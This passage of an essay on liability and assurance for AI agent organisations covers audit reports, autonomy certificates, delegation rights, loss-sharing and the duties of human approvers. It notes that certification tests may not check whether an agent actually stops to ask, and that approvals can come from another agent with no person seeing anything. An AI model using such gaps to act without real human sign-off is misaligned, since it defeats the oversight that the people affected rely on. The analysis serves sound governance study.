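The treasurer needs assurance about the deployed organisation, and neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor AIUC-1 supplies all of it. An accounting standard, ISAE 3402, could be adapted. Under it, an auditor reports on the controls of an outside provider, such as a payroll company, whose work affects its clients' accounts. A type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a type 2 report also covers whether they worked throughout a period. The report can also list controls that the client has to operate itself. For the accounts firm's agents, these might include providing each supplier's known phone number.

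### Certificates for autonomy and delegation

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes certifying how far an agent may act without its user. It defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. At the approver level, the agent plans and works alone, and turns to the user only when it is blocked or needs sign-off on a consequential action. At the observer level, the user can read the logs and press an emergency stop but has no other control.

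To get a certificate, a developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", a set of evidence that the agent stays at or below a given level of autonomy. An outside body would run private tests and, if satisfied, issue a certificate for that agent's model, prompts, tools and environment. A change to any of these could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would then have to apply for renewal. An operator who edits an agent organisation's prompts every week would therefore need either constant renewals or a rule about which edits require one. Feng and colleagues suggest a faster procedure for minor changes.

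The proposed test starts with no user involvement and increases it until the agent's success rate reaches a threshold, so it measures the least help the agent needs. An agent that can do the job alone would look fully autonomous, even if its developer designed it to ask first. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's argument that autonomy is a design choice separate from capability. A certifier would therefore also have to test whether the agent actually stops to ask.

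A reader of such a certificate could also seriously misunderstand the word "approver". Feng and colleagues define a user as a person or an AI system, so an agent certified at the approver level could get all its approvals from another agent, and no person would need to see anything. They also acknowledge the danger of rubber-stamping, and point out that two agents can pose similar risks if only a simple click separates their levels.

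Regulators have begun to use the same vocabulary. The FCA's *The Mills Review*, a July 2026 study of AI in retail finance, uses a spectrum with the same five roles. In the examples in Mondaq's *The Mills Review* (2026), AI at the fourth level prepares an application or transfer for a person to approve, and at the fifth it carries out approved actions and logs them for review.

A different kind of certificate would determine which agents other firms have to admit. In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) ask who should decide whether a person may use an agent inside an existing online account. In their economic model of a user, an agent provider and a platform, users and providers invest too little if the platform can block agents at will, because it could shut them out after they have invested. If users instead have an unconditional right to delegate, providers invest too little in safety,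 because some of the harm falls on others.

Zhang and Xu favour a conditional right of access. A platform could not refuse a certified agent merely because it is a machine, but the agent would have to be authorised by its user, revocable, auditable and within limits on data and traffic. In their simulations this arrangement loses less value than either extreme, though they chose the figures for illustration rather than estimating them from real disputes. A certificate that helps an agent gain access is also worth more to the firm that obtains it, so firms would be more tempted to look for a lenient certifier. The certificate would cover the agent's right to use the company's bank account, but not whether a payment from that account was correct.

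### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). When many officials contribute to a decision, it can be hard to find anyone who is responsible for the result. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). She argued for strict liability for defects in consumer software, which means that a party pays for the harm even if no one proves it was careless.

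The operator is the natural candidate to answer for an agent's error. It chooses the model and sets the permissions. It also controls most of the records, so an injured client may be unable to prove carelessness without its help. The operator can also spread the cost of errors through prices and insurance.

A firm that bears only part of a loss may not buy a check that is worth more than it costs. Suppose, using invented figures, that an accounts firm's agents have a 10% chance each year of sending 400,000 to a fraudster, an expected loss of 40,000. A check against the phone carrier's log would cost 15,000 a year and cut the chance to 2%, reducing the expected loss by 32,000. A firm that bears the whole loss will buy the check. If the contract makes it bear only 40% of any loss, it will not, because the check would save it only 12,800 a year, less than the 15,000 cost.

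Critics of strict responsibility can object that an operator would pay for faults it could not have found, such as a defect hidden in the model, and that a client whose losses are fully covered has less reason to keep its list of phone numbers up to date. A small operator may also be unable to pay. Insurance helps with that if premiums rise when controls are poor.

The alternative is to divide the loss by degree of control, as the court in the car dealers' case required. This seems fairer when several parties could have prevented the harm, and it keeps the client careful. But the parties need good evidence of who controlled what, and the formal measures of responsibility can give different shares for the same facts. As the figures above show, fixed shares can also leave nobody with enough reason to pay for a worthwhile check. One remedy is to assign each control to one party, which bears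 the full loss when that control fails. The client would answer for a wrong phone number, and the accounts firm for a missing call.

Fixed shares of liability do make compensation faster. Since October 2024, UK payment firms have had to reimburse individuals, very small businesses and charities for many payments made to fraudsters, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms each pay half, so the victim does not have to wait for them to work out who was more at fault. A large company whose treasurer released a bad payment run would not qualify.

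### When the nearest person takes the blame

The third approach is to put duties on the human approver. American courts already do this with lawyers, who certify by signing a court document that they have reasonably inquired into its contents. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), one lawyer used ChatGPT for research and another signed the filing without checking the cases it cited, several of which did not exist. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. The signer had the authority to refuse to sign and could have found the fault by looking up the cases.

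Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) explains why such duties can be unfair elsewhere. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the person nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failure, despite having had little real control. This protects the system and its builders.

The treasurer's green tick has the same defect as a control-room light in one of her cases, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The light indicated that the system had sent a valve the signal to close. Operators took it to mean that the valve was closed, when it was stuck open.

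Responsibility was harder to assign when an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver had been watching a video on her phone and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors had decided not to charge Uber. US accident investigators named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber's risk assessment, its supervision of drivers and its lack of measures against complacency. The driver was at fault, but so was Uber, which relied on one person to stay alert for hours when almost nothing happened.

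A common reply to Elish is that the law can make approvers' duties fair by requiring employers to give them the means to do the job. Article 26 of the AI Act takes this approach by requiring competence, training, authority and support. Ben Green is less hopeful. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and found that people mostly cannot perform the oversight they require. The policies can therefore legitimise faulty systems while shifting the blame to front-line staff. Green would require an agency to provide evidence that its form of oversight works before it adopts a system.

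The approval experiments support Green's doubts. Even with the best display, Hossain and colleagues' volunteers approved 24.2% of unsafe requests. If an equally good treasurer faced ten bad payments a year, and the misses were independent, the chance of approving at least one would be 1 − 0.758¹⁰, or about 94%. A rule that punished treasurers like this for approving any bad payment would punish nearly all of them within a year.

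A fairer duty would govern the reviewer's conduct, requiring them to open the evidence, refuse approval when it is missing and report when there is no time to look. A treasurer who did this but still missed a skilful fraud would have met the duty, and the loss would fall on the operator that chose to rely on a reviewer with a known error rate. Proving whether the treasurer met the duty requires a record of what the screen showed, how long the treasurer had, and whether anyone had ever refused a payment without suffering for it.
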